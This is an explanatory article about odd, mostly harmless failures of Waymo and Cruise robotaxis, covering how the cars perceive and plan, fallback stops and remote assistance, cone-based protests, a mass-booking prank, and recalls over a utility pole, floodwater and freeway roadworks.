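# Odd harmless failures of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis and what they show about machine error

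## How a driverless taxi drives, stops and asks for help

A robotaxi is a taxi with no driver in it. An automated driving system, made up of sensors, computers and software, does all of the driving, and passengers hail the car through an app. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, pioneered the service in San Francisco. Cars from both companies have failed in ways that puzzled people on the street and mostly hurt no one.

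In an early case, on April 1, 2022, San Francisco police stopped a Cruise car on Clement Street for driving without headlights after 10 p.m. According to FOX6's *Driverless car pulled over by San Francisco police*, an officer walked up to the driver's window, found nobody at the wheel and went back towards the patrol car. The Cruise car then drove on through the intersection, pulled over again and switched on its hazard lights. Marioni (2022) wrote in Fortune that it looked as if the car was making a run for it, but Cruise said on Twitter that the car had yielded to the police vehicle and then pulled over (Space Daily, *Driverless car stopped in San Francisco puzzles cops*, 2022).

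The missing headlights were plainly a fault. The short drive across the intersection may also have been a fault, or the software may have done what Cruise's engineers wanted. We can't tell which from the video alone. Cases like this one raise the question of what people can learn from machine errors before those errors hurt anyone. To answer it, we first need to know how the cars work.

### The two companies

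Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and became a separate company in December 2016. According to the investment researchers at Contrary Research, in 2020 it became the first company to offer the public taxi rides without a safety driver (an employee who sits at the wheel, ready to take over), in Chandler, Arizona. Cruise was the first to sell driverless rides in San Francisco. It started in June 2022 and was allowed to carry passengers only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. (Guzman, 2023, *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers*). In October 2023 California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise then halted its driverless cars everywhere. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

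In August 2026 Waymo had nearly 4,000 cars, up from about 700 early in 2025, and was providing about 500,000 paid trips a week in 15 metropolitan areas, according to a New York Times article that ran in The Star as *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities with service in early September, so the figure depends on the source and what it counts as a city. The company reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, Stumpf (2026) wrote in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. In November 2026 Waymo took its cars off freeways across the country after California banned them from its freeways, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026).

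### From sensors to steering

Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane, while a cyclist approaches from the other direction. The taxi can wait, or it can cross the centre line and go around. Waymo has published enough about its software to show roughly how the taxi decides.

A driverless taxi starts with a stored map. Before Waymo opens service in a city, it sends cars with sensors down each street to build a detailed three-dimensional model, which also lets a taxi work out its position when satellite navigation fails. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the map a "prior", a statistician's word for what one expects before looking. The map supplies the lanes and the centre line, so the onboard computer can use its processing power for whatever is new, such as a detour, a temporary stop sign or, here, the van. Waymo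 treats the map as one more input alongside the sensors and updates it continuously, but streets still change faster than maps do, and the software must then favour the sensor data over the map.

Robotaxis sense their surroundings mainly with lidar, cameras and radar. Lidar measures distance by bouncing laser pulses off nearby surfaces, which gives the shape and position of nearby objects. Cameras capture colour and details such as a lit hazard light or the text on a sign. Radar measures how fast things are moving and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. The cars also carry microphones that pick up sirens.

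The software then turns these readings into objects. A component Waymo calls the sensor fusion encoder matches lidar measurements to the corresponding pixels in the camera images to locate each vehicle, pedestrian and traffic cone. In older systems, programmers chose what to record about each object, such as its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on, but Waymo's software learns from driving data which features matter. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* compares the result to the way a language model represents words, as a list of numbers whose format nobody designed by hand.

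A slower component runs alongside this fast one and interprets the scene as a whole. It is a vision-language model (a model that handles images and text together) that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lanes beside it may be free, so a taxi relying only on geometry would drive past. The vision-language model can provide a signal that prompts the system to turn around or take another route.

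Both components feed a third, the world decoder. It predicts what other road users will do next, such as whether the van is about to pull away and where the cyclist will be in three seconds. It also generates possible paths for the taxi and picks an action based on its training. A separate validation layer then blocks any proposed path that exceeds physical limits, breaks traffic law or risks a collision. The computer turns the remaining path into steering, acceleration and braking, then repeats the cycle with new sensor data.

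Suppose the taxi sits behind the van for ten minutes. The software may have classed the van as a vehicle waiting in traffic, which would make waiting the right choice. It may have recognised a parked van but predicted that the cyclist would leave no gap. Or the decoder may have found a good path that the validation layer rejected. A bystander couldn't tell which of these had happened. Engineers often can, because Waymo keeps its components separate enough to examine each one's output. This is one of the company's reasons for rejecting "pure end-to-end" systems, in which a single network takes in raw sensor data and puts out steering commands. Such systems "are not able to meet our safety bar", a Waymo executive says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Outsiders rarely see the logs, so for most incidents the public explanation is whatever the company chose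 to release or a regulator required it to file.

The date of a failure also matters. Waymo moved gradually from many small specialised modules to a few large models, and Cruise ran different software altogether, so two stalls three years apart may look alike but have unrelated causes.

### Stopping as a fallback

When a driverless car cannot continue a trip, its automated driving system has to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself. The term comes from J3016, the SAE International standard that defines levels of driving automation. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) defines it, roughly, as where a vehicle stops, and what it does while stopped, when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), a European glossary entry from FAME, says the reasons for ending a trip include a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system, and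 departure from the conditions the system was built for.

Where and how a driverless vehicle should stop depends on the situation. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry by the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might steer to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt on the spot. Waymo similarly tells riders on a help page that the car will pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road.

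These definitions cover the risk of a crash but not the delay to other traffic. A taxi that halts in the middle of an intersection with its hazard lights on may have reached a minimal risk condition exactly as its engineers intended, while also holding up a bus or a fire engine. After a Cruise car stopped in a San Francisco intersection for no visible reason and drivers honked and steered around it, a company spokesperson told Guzman in January 2023 that the cars sometimes "enter a fail state" and pause for extended periods, because they were built to err on the side of caution when unsure of the safest path. This defence is partly fair, since a stopped car is less likely to hit someone than one that keeps moving when its software is unsure, but the stop delays everyone else who needs the road. A stall is an unplanned stop in traffic that lasts until the software, a remote worker or a person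 on the spot resolves it, and stalls make up a large part of the record.

### Remote assistance

When the car is unsure about a situation, it can ask a person for help before the delay becomes a long stop. In remote assistance, people at a distance answer the car's questions or suggest a path, while the car keeps control of the driving. In the case of the van, a worker might look through the cameras and confirm that it has parked. Waymo's staff do not watch the cars continuously. Waymo explained in *Advice, not control* (2026) that they respond to requests from the software, which can use or reject their advice. In February 2026 about 70 of these workers were on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds one way from American centres and 250 from those abroad.

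In 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, how often their cars need this help, and all seven refused to answer (*Remote Back Seat Operators*). Figures from California's utilities regulator give a partial answer. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 remote assistance stops in the state in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per thousand miles, which is about one every 200 miles. Most of these stops were presumably too brief or uneventful for anyone to film.

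Remote workers in the industry usually advise the car rather than steer it, but there are exceptions. Tesla told Markey's office that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a more senior group in the United States, the Event Response Team, that deals with police, collisions and towing. It can move a car a very short distance at very low speed, for example from a freeway lane onto the shoulder. When remote help is not enough, somebody has to go to the car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who got into a Waymo and, with the company on the line, took nearly a minute to disengage the driving system, then drove the car into a parking garage.

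Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicles, thinks Waymo overstates the difference between advising a car and driving it. He argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a worker who tells the car what colour a traffic light is has performed part of the driving task, whether or not that worker can steer. His argument is useful at least for explaining failures. Federal investigators found that one Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The worker misread the scene and the software accepted the answer, so "machine error" describes that event only loosely. California's 2026 rules set licensing and training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

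A more basic limit of remote assistance is that the software has to detect a problem before it can ask for help. Koopman told the New York Times that the cars often do not recognise when they are in trouble. A Waymo spokesperson replied that the rate of unusual failures was falling as the company expanded. If Koopman is right, the cars that stop and ask are the easier problem, because a car that drives on without detecting its error gets no help.

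### Sorting the errors

Psychologists have a standard way to sort human error, set out in James Reason's *Human Error* (1990). A slip is a correct plan carried out wrongly, as when a driver means to brake but presses the accelerator. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to turn on the headlights at night. A mistake is a faulty plan carried out as intended, as when a driver misjudges the speed of an oncoming car and turns across its path. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, such as speeding.

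Reason's categories depend on what the person intended, so they are awkward to apply to software. The Cruise car on Clement Street had its lights off, which would almost certainly be a lapse if a human were driving. A computer does not forget a switch the way a tired person does, so the fault needs another explanation, perhaps a wrong setting or a missing check.

An alien error is a mistake that a competent human driver would be very unlikely to make in the same situation. Each failure has to be checked against this definition, because many onlookers think no human would have done such a thing, and first impressions are unreliable. Driving without headlights is not an alien error, because people do it every night. A case from Austin is harder to classify. Robert Foster, a cyclist, saw a Cruise car drift into a bike lane and waited at the intersection to see whether others would do the same.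 He told Guzman that within minutes one Cruise car and then another turned left into the same lane. Human drivers stray into bike lanes too, so no single turn was an alien error, but the repetition was strange. Cruise said it was reviewing its "lane-mapping in that area", which suggests a shared cause.

Engineers use the term "edge case" for a situation they did not prepare the software for. The term suggests something rare, but Matthew Raifman, who researches autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out to the New York Times that some of these situations are unusual only for the machines. Crowds leaving a festival, for example, are normal on a weekend in a big city, and most human drivers have encountered them.

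A low-stakes failure is one that causes no injury and little damage, however dangerous the manoeuvre was. That outcome depends partly on luck. On July 4, 2026, at least two Waymo cars in San Francisco drove over exploding fireworks. One was carrying Rose Peterson and her fiancé, who saw a man run into the road and light a firework in front of them before the car rolled forward over it. The car smelled of burning but kept going until it stalled at another intersection, and the couple walked the rest of the way to their hotel. The other car caught fire. Peterson's ride was low-stakes, but it was also a near miss, an event that did no harm but could have under slightly different conditions.

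## Cars that stop and stay stopped, with or without a cone on the hood

In July 2023 anonymous activists in San Francisco began telling people how to stop a robotaxi with a traffic cone. They called the protest the "Week of Cone". Their group, Safe Street Rebel, campaigns against cars and for public transport. The members objected to Waymo and Cruise using the city as a testing ground, and California's Public Utilities Commission was about to vote on letting the companies run their taxis there at all hours. Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, quotes their video instructions: find a cone, make sure the car is empty and place the cone gently on the hood. According to LAist, the group also had ground rules, such as leaving cars on bus routes alone.

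KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes two people in masks running into the street, setting a cone on the hood of a driverless car and riding off on electric bikes. The car's side lights began to flash orange, and it stayed where it was. The activists, who had already done this dozens of times, expected it to sit there until someone removed the cone.

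A copy of the video drew more than three million views in two days, and both companies responded without saying whether the trick worked. Waymo's spokesperson Katherine Barna called the activists' understanding of the cars "incorrect" and the coning "vandalism", SFist (2023) reported. Cruise cited benefits of its cars, such as free rides for late-night workers, and warned that obstructing them "risks creating traffic congestion for local residents", which was similar to the activists' complaint about the cars. The commission later approved the expansion by three votes to one.

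### What the cone may do to the car

Nobody outside the companies knows for certain why the cone worked. NPR, whose story KQED ran, asked both companies why, and neither answered.

The activists found the method by accident when a few of them, out walking one night, saw a disabled robotaxi with a cone on its hood, according to a press report in Schneier's *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone* (2023), a post on a computer security blog. Someone may have put the cone there to mark the car as out of service. The activists tried it on a working car, and the car stopped. They suspected that the cone partly blocked the lidar on the roof. This is plausible, since an object on the hood hides some of the road ahead, but the software would still have data from the car's cameras and radar.

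IFLScience suggests a different cause, a safety mechanism that stops the car when the software detects an object on or just in front of the hood. Such a rule would keep a car from driving on after hitting a pedestrian. A third possibility is that the software recognises the cone as a sign of roadworks and treats the space around it as closed. But The Truth About Cars' *SF Residents Disable Autonomous Vehicles With Traffic Cones* reports that the activists claimed in their videos that any fairly large object would work, and recommended cones because they are easy to find. If a cardboard box, which has no meaning in traffic, also stops the car, the cone's meaning can't be the cause.

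It is harder to tell whether a cone stops the car by blocking its lidar or by triggering a safety rule against moving with anything on the hood, and both explanations may be partly right. One test would be to put a thin, flat object on the hood that leaves the sensors' view clear. The car should drive on if a blocked view is the cause and stay put if the rule is. No one seems to have published such a test.

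It is also unclear whether a cone on the hood still stops a robotaxi, because Cruise's cars are gone and Waymo has replaced much of its software since 2023. The nearest recent case is in Denver, where Waymo opened service in September 2026 and a man has since thrown eggs at its cars at least 30 times, by Waymo's count. According to a police report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), he stops his Toyota in front of a taxi, takes cones out of the trunk and places them around the taxi. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the cones work because Waymo's software treats them as marking a no-go zone. This case is weak evidence about a single cone on the hood, since the man puts a ring of cones on the road and blocks the taxi with his car as well. It does show that cones can still trap a Waymo, which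 is hard to avoid because a taxi that ignored cones would drive into roadworks.

The companies have had little help from the law either. SFist's *Renegade Group Disabling Self-Driving Cars With Orange Cones Speaks Out* (2023) called coning a legal grey area because the activists did no damage. Denver's prosecutors took a similar view in November 2026 and declined to file charges, although Waymo had spent about $2,000 on cleaning.

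### Fifty taxis on a dead-end street

Outsiders can also exploit a robotaxi's predictable behaviour without touching the car. In July 2025, a software engineer named Riley Walz gathered 50 people at dusk on what he called San Francisco's longest dead-end street, which is near Coit Tower according to Hoodline (2025). They all ordered a Waymo at the same time. Walz publicized the prank that October as the first "Waymo DDOS", after the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers send a website so many requests that it can't serve its real users.

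Nobody got into the cars. *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025) quotes Walz as saying that they waited about ten minutes, charged a $5 no-show fee and left. Waymo eventually switched off all rides within two blocks until the morning. Three or four human drivers came through in the meantime, and Walz says they laughed and drove around the queue. *50 Waymos Sent to Dead-End SF Street in Prankster's DDOS Attack* (SFist, 2025) reports that he thought Waymo had "handled this well" and compared the crush to the end of a big concert.

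Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos*, treats the prank as a security weakness. That seems fair, although nobody broke into anything and each car did its job. The weakness was in the dispatch system, which sent a car to everyone who asked. A human cab driver who turned into a dead end full of empty cabs would probably have called the dispatcher or left. The harm was small because Waymo could close two blocks to the whole fleet at once. Doing so would have been much more disruptive if the crowd had chosen the streets around a hospital or a railway station.

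### The freezing robot problem

Most stalls don't involve a cone or a prankster. In January 2023 a Waymo stopped in a San Francisco intersection shortly before 9 a.m. and backed up traffic until staff came to move it. A spokesperson told Guzman that Waymo's cars stop for safety reasons and that such events are infrequent for the miles driven. San Francisco officials were more concerned. They had received reports of 92 incidents involving Cruise cars in the second half of 2022, most of them on streets with many accidents or with public transport.

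The cautious "fail state" Cruise described explains why a car stops when its software is uncertain, but not why that uncertainty can last ten minutes in a place where human drivers pass without trouble. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, who studied open-source driving software, told NPR that overly cautious programming is part of the reason. Wan's findings do not cover Waymo's or Cruise's software.

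Robotics researchers have studied a similar failure for years. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, call it the freezing robot problem. When a mobile robot tries to cross a crowd and its surroundings become complex enough, the planner (the software that chooses a path) rejects every way forward as unsafe, and the robot freezes or makes needless manoeuvres.

The usual explanation starts from the fact that predictions get worse the further ahead they reach. Suppose the software predicts where a pedestrian will be t seconds from now, and the standard deviation of that prediction, which measures its typical error, is 0.5√t metres. (The square root is what one gets if the person drifts at random.) Take a band that extends two standard deviations to either side of the predicted position, which should contain the pedestrian about 95 percent of the time. Its width is four standard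 deviations, or 2√t metres:

| Seconds ahead | Standard deviation | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m | 2 m |
| 2 | 0.71 m | 2.8 m |
| 3 | 0.87 m | 3.5 m |
| 4 | 1 m | 4 m |

A typical lane is about 3.5 metres wide, so at four seconds a band centred on the lane covers all of it, although the pedestrian will take up only about half a metre. A planner that is not allowed to enter the band has no path left. With a few more pedestrians, the bands cover the next lane too. Waiting may not help, because the software makes a new forecast a second later, and its bands widen in the same way. The numbers are invented to illustrate how a car can stay stuck for as long as people keep moving around it.

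*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this growth "uncertainty explosion" and lists it as one cause of freezing. Trautman and Krause concluded that uncertainty in the predictions has "little to do with" freezing, and that even perfect forecasts of each person would not prevent it. The planners they criticise forecast other people's movements as if those people will not react to the robot. With such a planner, a five-metre taxi trying to join a line of slow traffic with three-metre gaps would never find room, even if it knew exactly where every car would be for as long as it waited. A human driver would edge forward until somebody let them in.

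They propose predicting everyone's movements jointly, including the robot's, so that the planner can find paths on which each party gives way a little. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* later tested this among real pedestrians. At a density of nearly one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control. A planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a simple reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

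Researchers are still developing this idea. *JPPD* (2026) describes software that generates possible futures for the robot and the moving obstacles together, including one where the robot yields and one where it goes first, and then compares each future as a whole. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) reports that robots still freeze when their software overstates uncertainty about other people and understates it about the robot's own position. When the researchers overstated both uncertainties, the planner became reckless instead, because spreading the same probability over a much larger area pushed the estimated risk at any one spot below the threshold for stopping.

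It is unclear how far this explains robotaxi stalls. Neither Waymo nor Cruise appears to have attributed a particular stall to the freezing robot problem. Waymo may already use some version of the remedy, since its world decoder both predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the taxi. The theory fits a taxi stuck among people leaving a festival better than one stopped at a quiet intersection, and it does not fit a parked robotaxi with a cone on its hood.

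### The Arizona stall of 2021

Remote assistance, which is meant to get a stuck car moving again, made a stall worse in May 2021. A passenger who films his Waymo rides under the name JJRicks was in Chandler, Arizona, when his taxi reached a road where workers had closed the right lane. 4brad's *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation*, an article by the self-driving car commentator Brad Templeton, describes the video step by step. The cones made it clear which lane was closed only at the intersections. Elsewhere a driver saw two lanes with an occasional cone on the line between them. The software detected the cones, but the car stopped in the side street for minutes at a time.

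A remote worker then gave the taxi wrong instructions. Waymo admitted this but did not say what the instructions were. The taxi waited, moved off and stopped again between the two lanes, and Waymo sent a roadside crew. The car started driving on its own three times and got stuck again each time. Twice it left just as the rescue driver was preparing to get in. Each time it moved off, the system cancelled the rescue request, and a new one had to be made. Meanwhile, a road crew was removing the cones around it.

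In a statement quoted by UC Irvine (2021), Waymo conceded that "the situation was not ideal" but said the car had driven safely until help arrived. Templeton disagreed. The stalled taxi forced other drivers into the construction zone or the oncoming lane, and the rescue driver had to walk through traffic to reach it. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of South Carolina, was surprised that nobody had ordered the car to stay put. In Stanford CIS's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*, Smith blames poor coordination between the car, the remote staff and the crew on the road.

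Templeton was fairly forgiving about the initial confusion and even the bad advice, since both will happen occasionally, but the recovery bothered him. He wanted Waymo to lock the car once a rescue crew was near, and to keep the crew coming even when the car seemed to be working again. This is sensible, and it points to a weakness in the fail-safe idea, because a stop protects people only if they can rely on it. The Chandler taxi was arguably most dangerous when it started again, because a person was walking towards it, assuming it would stay still.

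### Whether a needless stop is the right error

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) question the minimal risk condition itself in *When Stopping Fails*. The concept assumes that a car that moves less is less likely to cause an accident, and that everyone else can adapt to a stationary car. They argue that the second assumption often fails on busy streets. In Austin, for example, several robotaxis pulled over during severe weather, as their safety design required, but some partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

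The researchers' evidence is a table of eleven incidents between 2022 and 2026, which they took from news reports, a legislative hearing and city documents and sorted into failures of perception, planning and control. Five of the eleven come from the same hearing, and one concerns a food delivery robot. Several are not really about stopping, including the Cruise car without headlights on Clement Street and a car that drove through emergency scenes. They acknowledge that the sample is small and that companies and agencies report incidents inconsistently. The table shows that a stop can do harm, including by delaying an ambulance, but not how often this happens or how many crashes the same caution prevented.

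Tandon and colleagues propose that cars should take direction from people on the spot as well as from their own sensors. A car would recognise an officer's hand signals, follow spoken instructions such as "pull over at the curb", receive digital notices of roadworks and accept more active guidance from remote staff. Some of this exists in early form. One gesture-recognition system they cite read traffic controllers' signals correctly almost 97 percent of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, but under controlled conditions and with a standard set of gestures. They also want the software to estimate how likely it is that the person giving an order has the authority to do so. This seems essential, because Safe Street Rebel needed a cone to stop a taxi, but could stop one just by telling it to if cars obeyed any confident stranger. The Chandler stall is a further warning, since the error there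 was in the human advice.

The case for stopping is still strong. Templeton, commenting under Schneier's post, called the response to the cone "Not even a bug at present but a feature" of a technology that should be very cautious in its first years. Another commenter pointed out that a car that drives on with something on its hood might be dragging a branch or a downed wire. A human driver would also stop for a cone on the hood, so stopping is a humanlike response. The robotaxi's behavior becomes strange when it stays there because it can't remove the cone, which a human driver would do before driving off within half a minute.

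Stopping is the better choice when the chance that moving on would injure someone, multiplied by the harm of that injury, is greater than the harm of staying put. Suppose an injury is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for five minutes. The car should then make a five-minute stop whenever the chance of an injury is above one in 10,000. Most of those stops would look foolish to bystanders, because in nearly every case the car could have moved on without hurting anyone. So a large number of needless stops doesn't by itself show that the design is bad.

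However, D varies a great deal. It is close to zero on an empty side street at night, but rises with every minute at a busy intersection or in front of an ambulance. It also includes new dangers. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (Nordhoff, 2023) analysed 325 public comments to California's regulator, including one from a resident who complained that the cars' "sudden, persistent stops" made other vehicles "move more erratically". People who write to a regulator are not a representative sample, but the mechanism is believable. "Erring on the side of caution" is most defensible in the first seconds of a stop, when the software really does lack information. After ten minutes it is a much weaker excuse, because the company has had time to look through the cameras and find out what is in the way.

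The default is hardest to defend when the person near the car is attacking it. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) describes passengers whose taxi stood still for about six minutes while a man tried to open the locked doors and said he wanted to kill them. Waymo's support line told them it would not direct the car away while someone was nearby. The car drove off only after bystanders distracted the man and he moved away. On May 9, 2026, two men stopped a Waymo in San Francisco, and one of them grabbed its bumper. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*, remote support declined the passenger's request to move the car while the men smashed its windows. A rule against driving with a person close to the car makes sense when a pedestrian has fallen in front of it. A remote worker can usually tell an attacker from an injured pedestrian,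 but the car could still run over the attacker if it drove off.

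## Driving onto wet concrete, floodwater and closed lanes

A robotaxi can also fail by driving on when it should stop. On the afternoon of August 15, 2023, a Cruise car drove into a construction site on Golden Gate Avenue in San Francisco, between Fillmore and Steiner streets, and got stuck in wet concrete. According to *Cruise AV Robotaxi Gets Stuck In Wet Concrete In San Francisco* (Mihalascu, 2023), the car, based on the Chevrolet Bolt, went only a short distance before its front wheels sank. Nobody was inside. Ubergizmo reported that Cruise employees later pulled the car back onto the road.

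Gizmodo's *Self-Driving Car in San Francisco Gets Stuck in Wet Concrete* quotes Paul Harvey, a resident who saw the stranded car: "It thinks it's a road and it ain't." Cruise gave little more detail. The company said one of its cars "drove into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete", that it had recovered the car, and that it was in contact with the city.

The statement leaves out how the crew had marked off the site, whether the software detected any cones or workers with flags, and whether the car contacted a remote worker for help. The word "stopped" is also ambiguous, because either the software or the concrete may have stopped the car. Cruise does not appear to have published a cause later, so any explanation has to start from how driverless cars in general decide where they can drive.

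### How the software judges a surface

A driverless car can't test whether the ground ahead will support its weight, so its software has to infer this from the surface's shape and appearance and from the stored map.

The software uses lidar to measure the shape of the road, looking for points that form a smooth, nearly level sheet. Points that rise above the sheet are probably an obstacle, and a sudden drop is probably a kerb or a hole. Lidar measures only the top of wet concrete, which workers level to match the street once it hardens, so it would have measured roughly the right shape for a road.

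A network trained on labelled pictures sorts each part of the camera image into road, pavement, grass and so on. Wet concrete is smooth and grey, much like finished concrete or damp asphalt, and the training set probably contains few pictures of it. The map still shows the ordinary lane that was there before the crew dug up the street.

All three checks could have indicated a road. They can fail together because none of them measures firmness, so a surface that looks like road and lies flat where a road used to be may pass all three every time. If the checks were independent and each missed one bad surface in 100, all three would miss the same surface only once in a million.

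Human drivers can't tell how firm concrete is from their seats either. They mostly notice the surroundings, such as a mixer truck, wooden boards around the slab or workers smoothing it. A robotaxi needs to use the same clues, so the missing details about the site matter. If cones closed off the block, the Cruise car failed to respond to both the cones and the concrete. If the crew had left a gap, a distracted person might have made the same mistake.

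### Two ways to get a hazard wrong

A car may drive into a hazard because its software does not recognise the hazard, or because it recognises the hazard but gives it too little weight against other factors. The two faults can look identical to a bystander, but they need different fixes.

A simple model shows the difference. Suppose the software estimates the probability that a path leads into a hazard, multiplies it by a cost for the harm, and picks the path with the lowest result. Waymo's software learned its choices from data and need not contain such a formula, but it has to make the same trade-off somehow. Now imagine a taxi on a freeway whose lane is about to merge into heavy traffic, while cones close the lane beside it. Merging carries a 10 percent chance of a collision with a cost of 200, so its expected cost is 20. The figures for the closed lane depend on the software:

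| State of the software | Estimated probability that the lane is closed | Cost of entering a closed lane | Expected cost of entering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the closure, gives it too little weight | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | Closed lane |
| Recognises the closure, gives it enough weight | 0.9 | 50 | 45 | Merge |
| Does not recognise the closure | 0.02 | 50 | 1 | Closed lane |

Raising the penalty for entering a closed lane from 10 to 50 fixes the underweighting, but it doesn't help when the software misses the closure and gives it a probability of 0.02, because almost any penalty multiplied by 0.02 is small. Engineers could raise the penalty above 1,000, but the taxi would then avoid any lane with a two percent chance of being closed, and it would brake or stall for a stray cone on the shoulder. A taxi that misses the closure also won't request remote assistance.

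Cruise's software probably failed to recognise the wet concrete, though this is only an inference from the fact that the car drove onto it. Waymo's later failures are better documented because the company filed recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. A recall filing reports a safety defect, and for robotaxis the remedy is usually a software update. Waymo writes its own filings, so they give the company's view of the defect.

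### The pole with a low damage score

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger in Phoenix tried to pull over in an alley and hit a wooden utility pole at low speed. The crash damaged the car and injured nobody. *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis to Give Telephone Poles a Higher ‘Damage Score’* (DeMattia, 2024) describes the alley as narrow and lined with poles that stood at street level, within yellow lines.

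NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for a car to hit a pole this way. The pole stood inside the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface. The perception system had assigned the pole a low "damage score". The pole was in the car's intended path, as it might be during a pullover. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have steered around.

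Waymo does not define the damage score in the filing. The name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do, which would let a car push through an overhanging twig but keep it away from a bollard. If so, the software detected the pole but gave the hazard too little weight by rating it as nearly harmless. The low score may still have started as a recognition error. For example, the software may have mistaken the pole for a tall weed, which would deserve a low score. The filing does not show which fault occurred, and the two are harder to separate in practice than in the table.

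The four conditions were probably linked in that alley. The poles all stood inside the road, similar poles would tend to get similar scores, and an alley contains few other objects to avoid, so the taxi only had to pull over in the wrong spot. If the conditions were independent and each held one time in 100, they would coincide once in 100 million.

Waymo had updated the software in all 672 of its cars by June 3. DeMattia reports that the update raised the damage score for poles. By June 6, the whole fleet was also using a map with improved road edges near poles. The map correction is a particularly good remedy because utility poles don't move. Once the map contains a hard edge, the car should keep its distance even if the perception system assigns the wrong score again.

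### The flooded road

Underweighting is easier to identify in the flood case. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo describes the defect in similar terms, saying that on higher-speed roads its cars tend to slow down for such water without stopping.

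Waymo doesn't explain why the speed of the road matters. A plausible reason is that stopping on a fast road risks a crash from behind, so the software may require more evidence before it stops there. If so, the same trade-off that makes robotaxis stall in city traffic would here make them keep driving when they should stop.

Slowing down is a poor compromise between stopping and driving on when water may be deep, because if it is deep, a slower car still ends up in it. Suppose that entering deep water does 100 units of harm at any speed, crossing shallow water does none and stopping does 5. Stopping is then the better choice once the chance of deep water exceeds five percent, and the software's label "potentially untraversable" should presumably mean a higher chance than that. Slowing would make sense if the car used the extra seconds to measure the depth, but lidar and cameras do that badly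 in muddy water.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict its cars from operating at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It applied these limits to all 3,791 affected cars. The limits keep the cars away from the hazard but don't change how the cars judge it. NHTSA wrote back that Waymo still had to describe the final remedy in an amended report. In November, *Waymo Doesn't Do Freeways, Can't Drive In The Rain* (Binkowski, 2026) linked to an Engadget report that Waymo had paused service in San Francisco after taxis got stuck on flooded streets. Those streets may fall outside the recall, which concerns higher-speed roads, but the cars evidently still had trouble with water.

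### Thirteen entries into freeway roadworks

Closed freeway lanes pose a different problem because the road surface is usually firm and looks normal, and the map shows a lane. Only a sign or a row of cones marks the closure. A car can fit between the cones, so software that checks just for physical obstacles will find a free path.

Freeways are not easy for robotaxis, partly because cars need more distance to stop at higher speeds. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways* (2026) quotes the journalist Andrew Hawkins, who wrote in The Verge that the industry had long assumed freeways would be "the easy part" because they have no jaywalkers. A car braking at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 141 metres from 65, so the software must recognise a closure almost seven times as far away. At 141 metres, a cone 70 centimetres tall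 appears a little over half as tall as the full moon. Stopping in a live freeway lane is also dangerous, so the car can't fall back on stopping as readily as it can on a city street.

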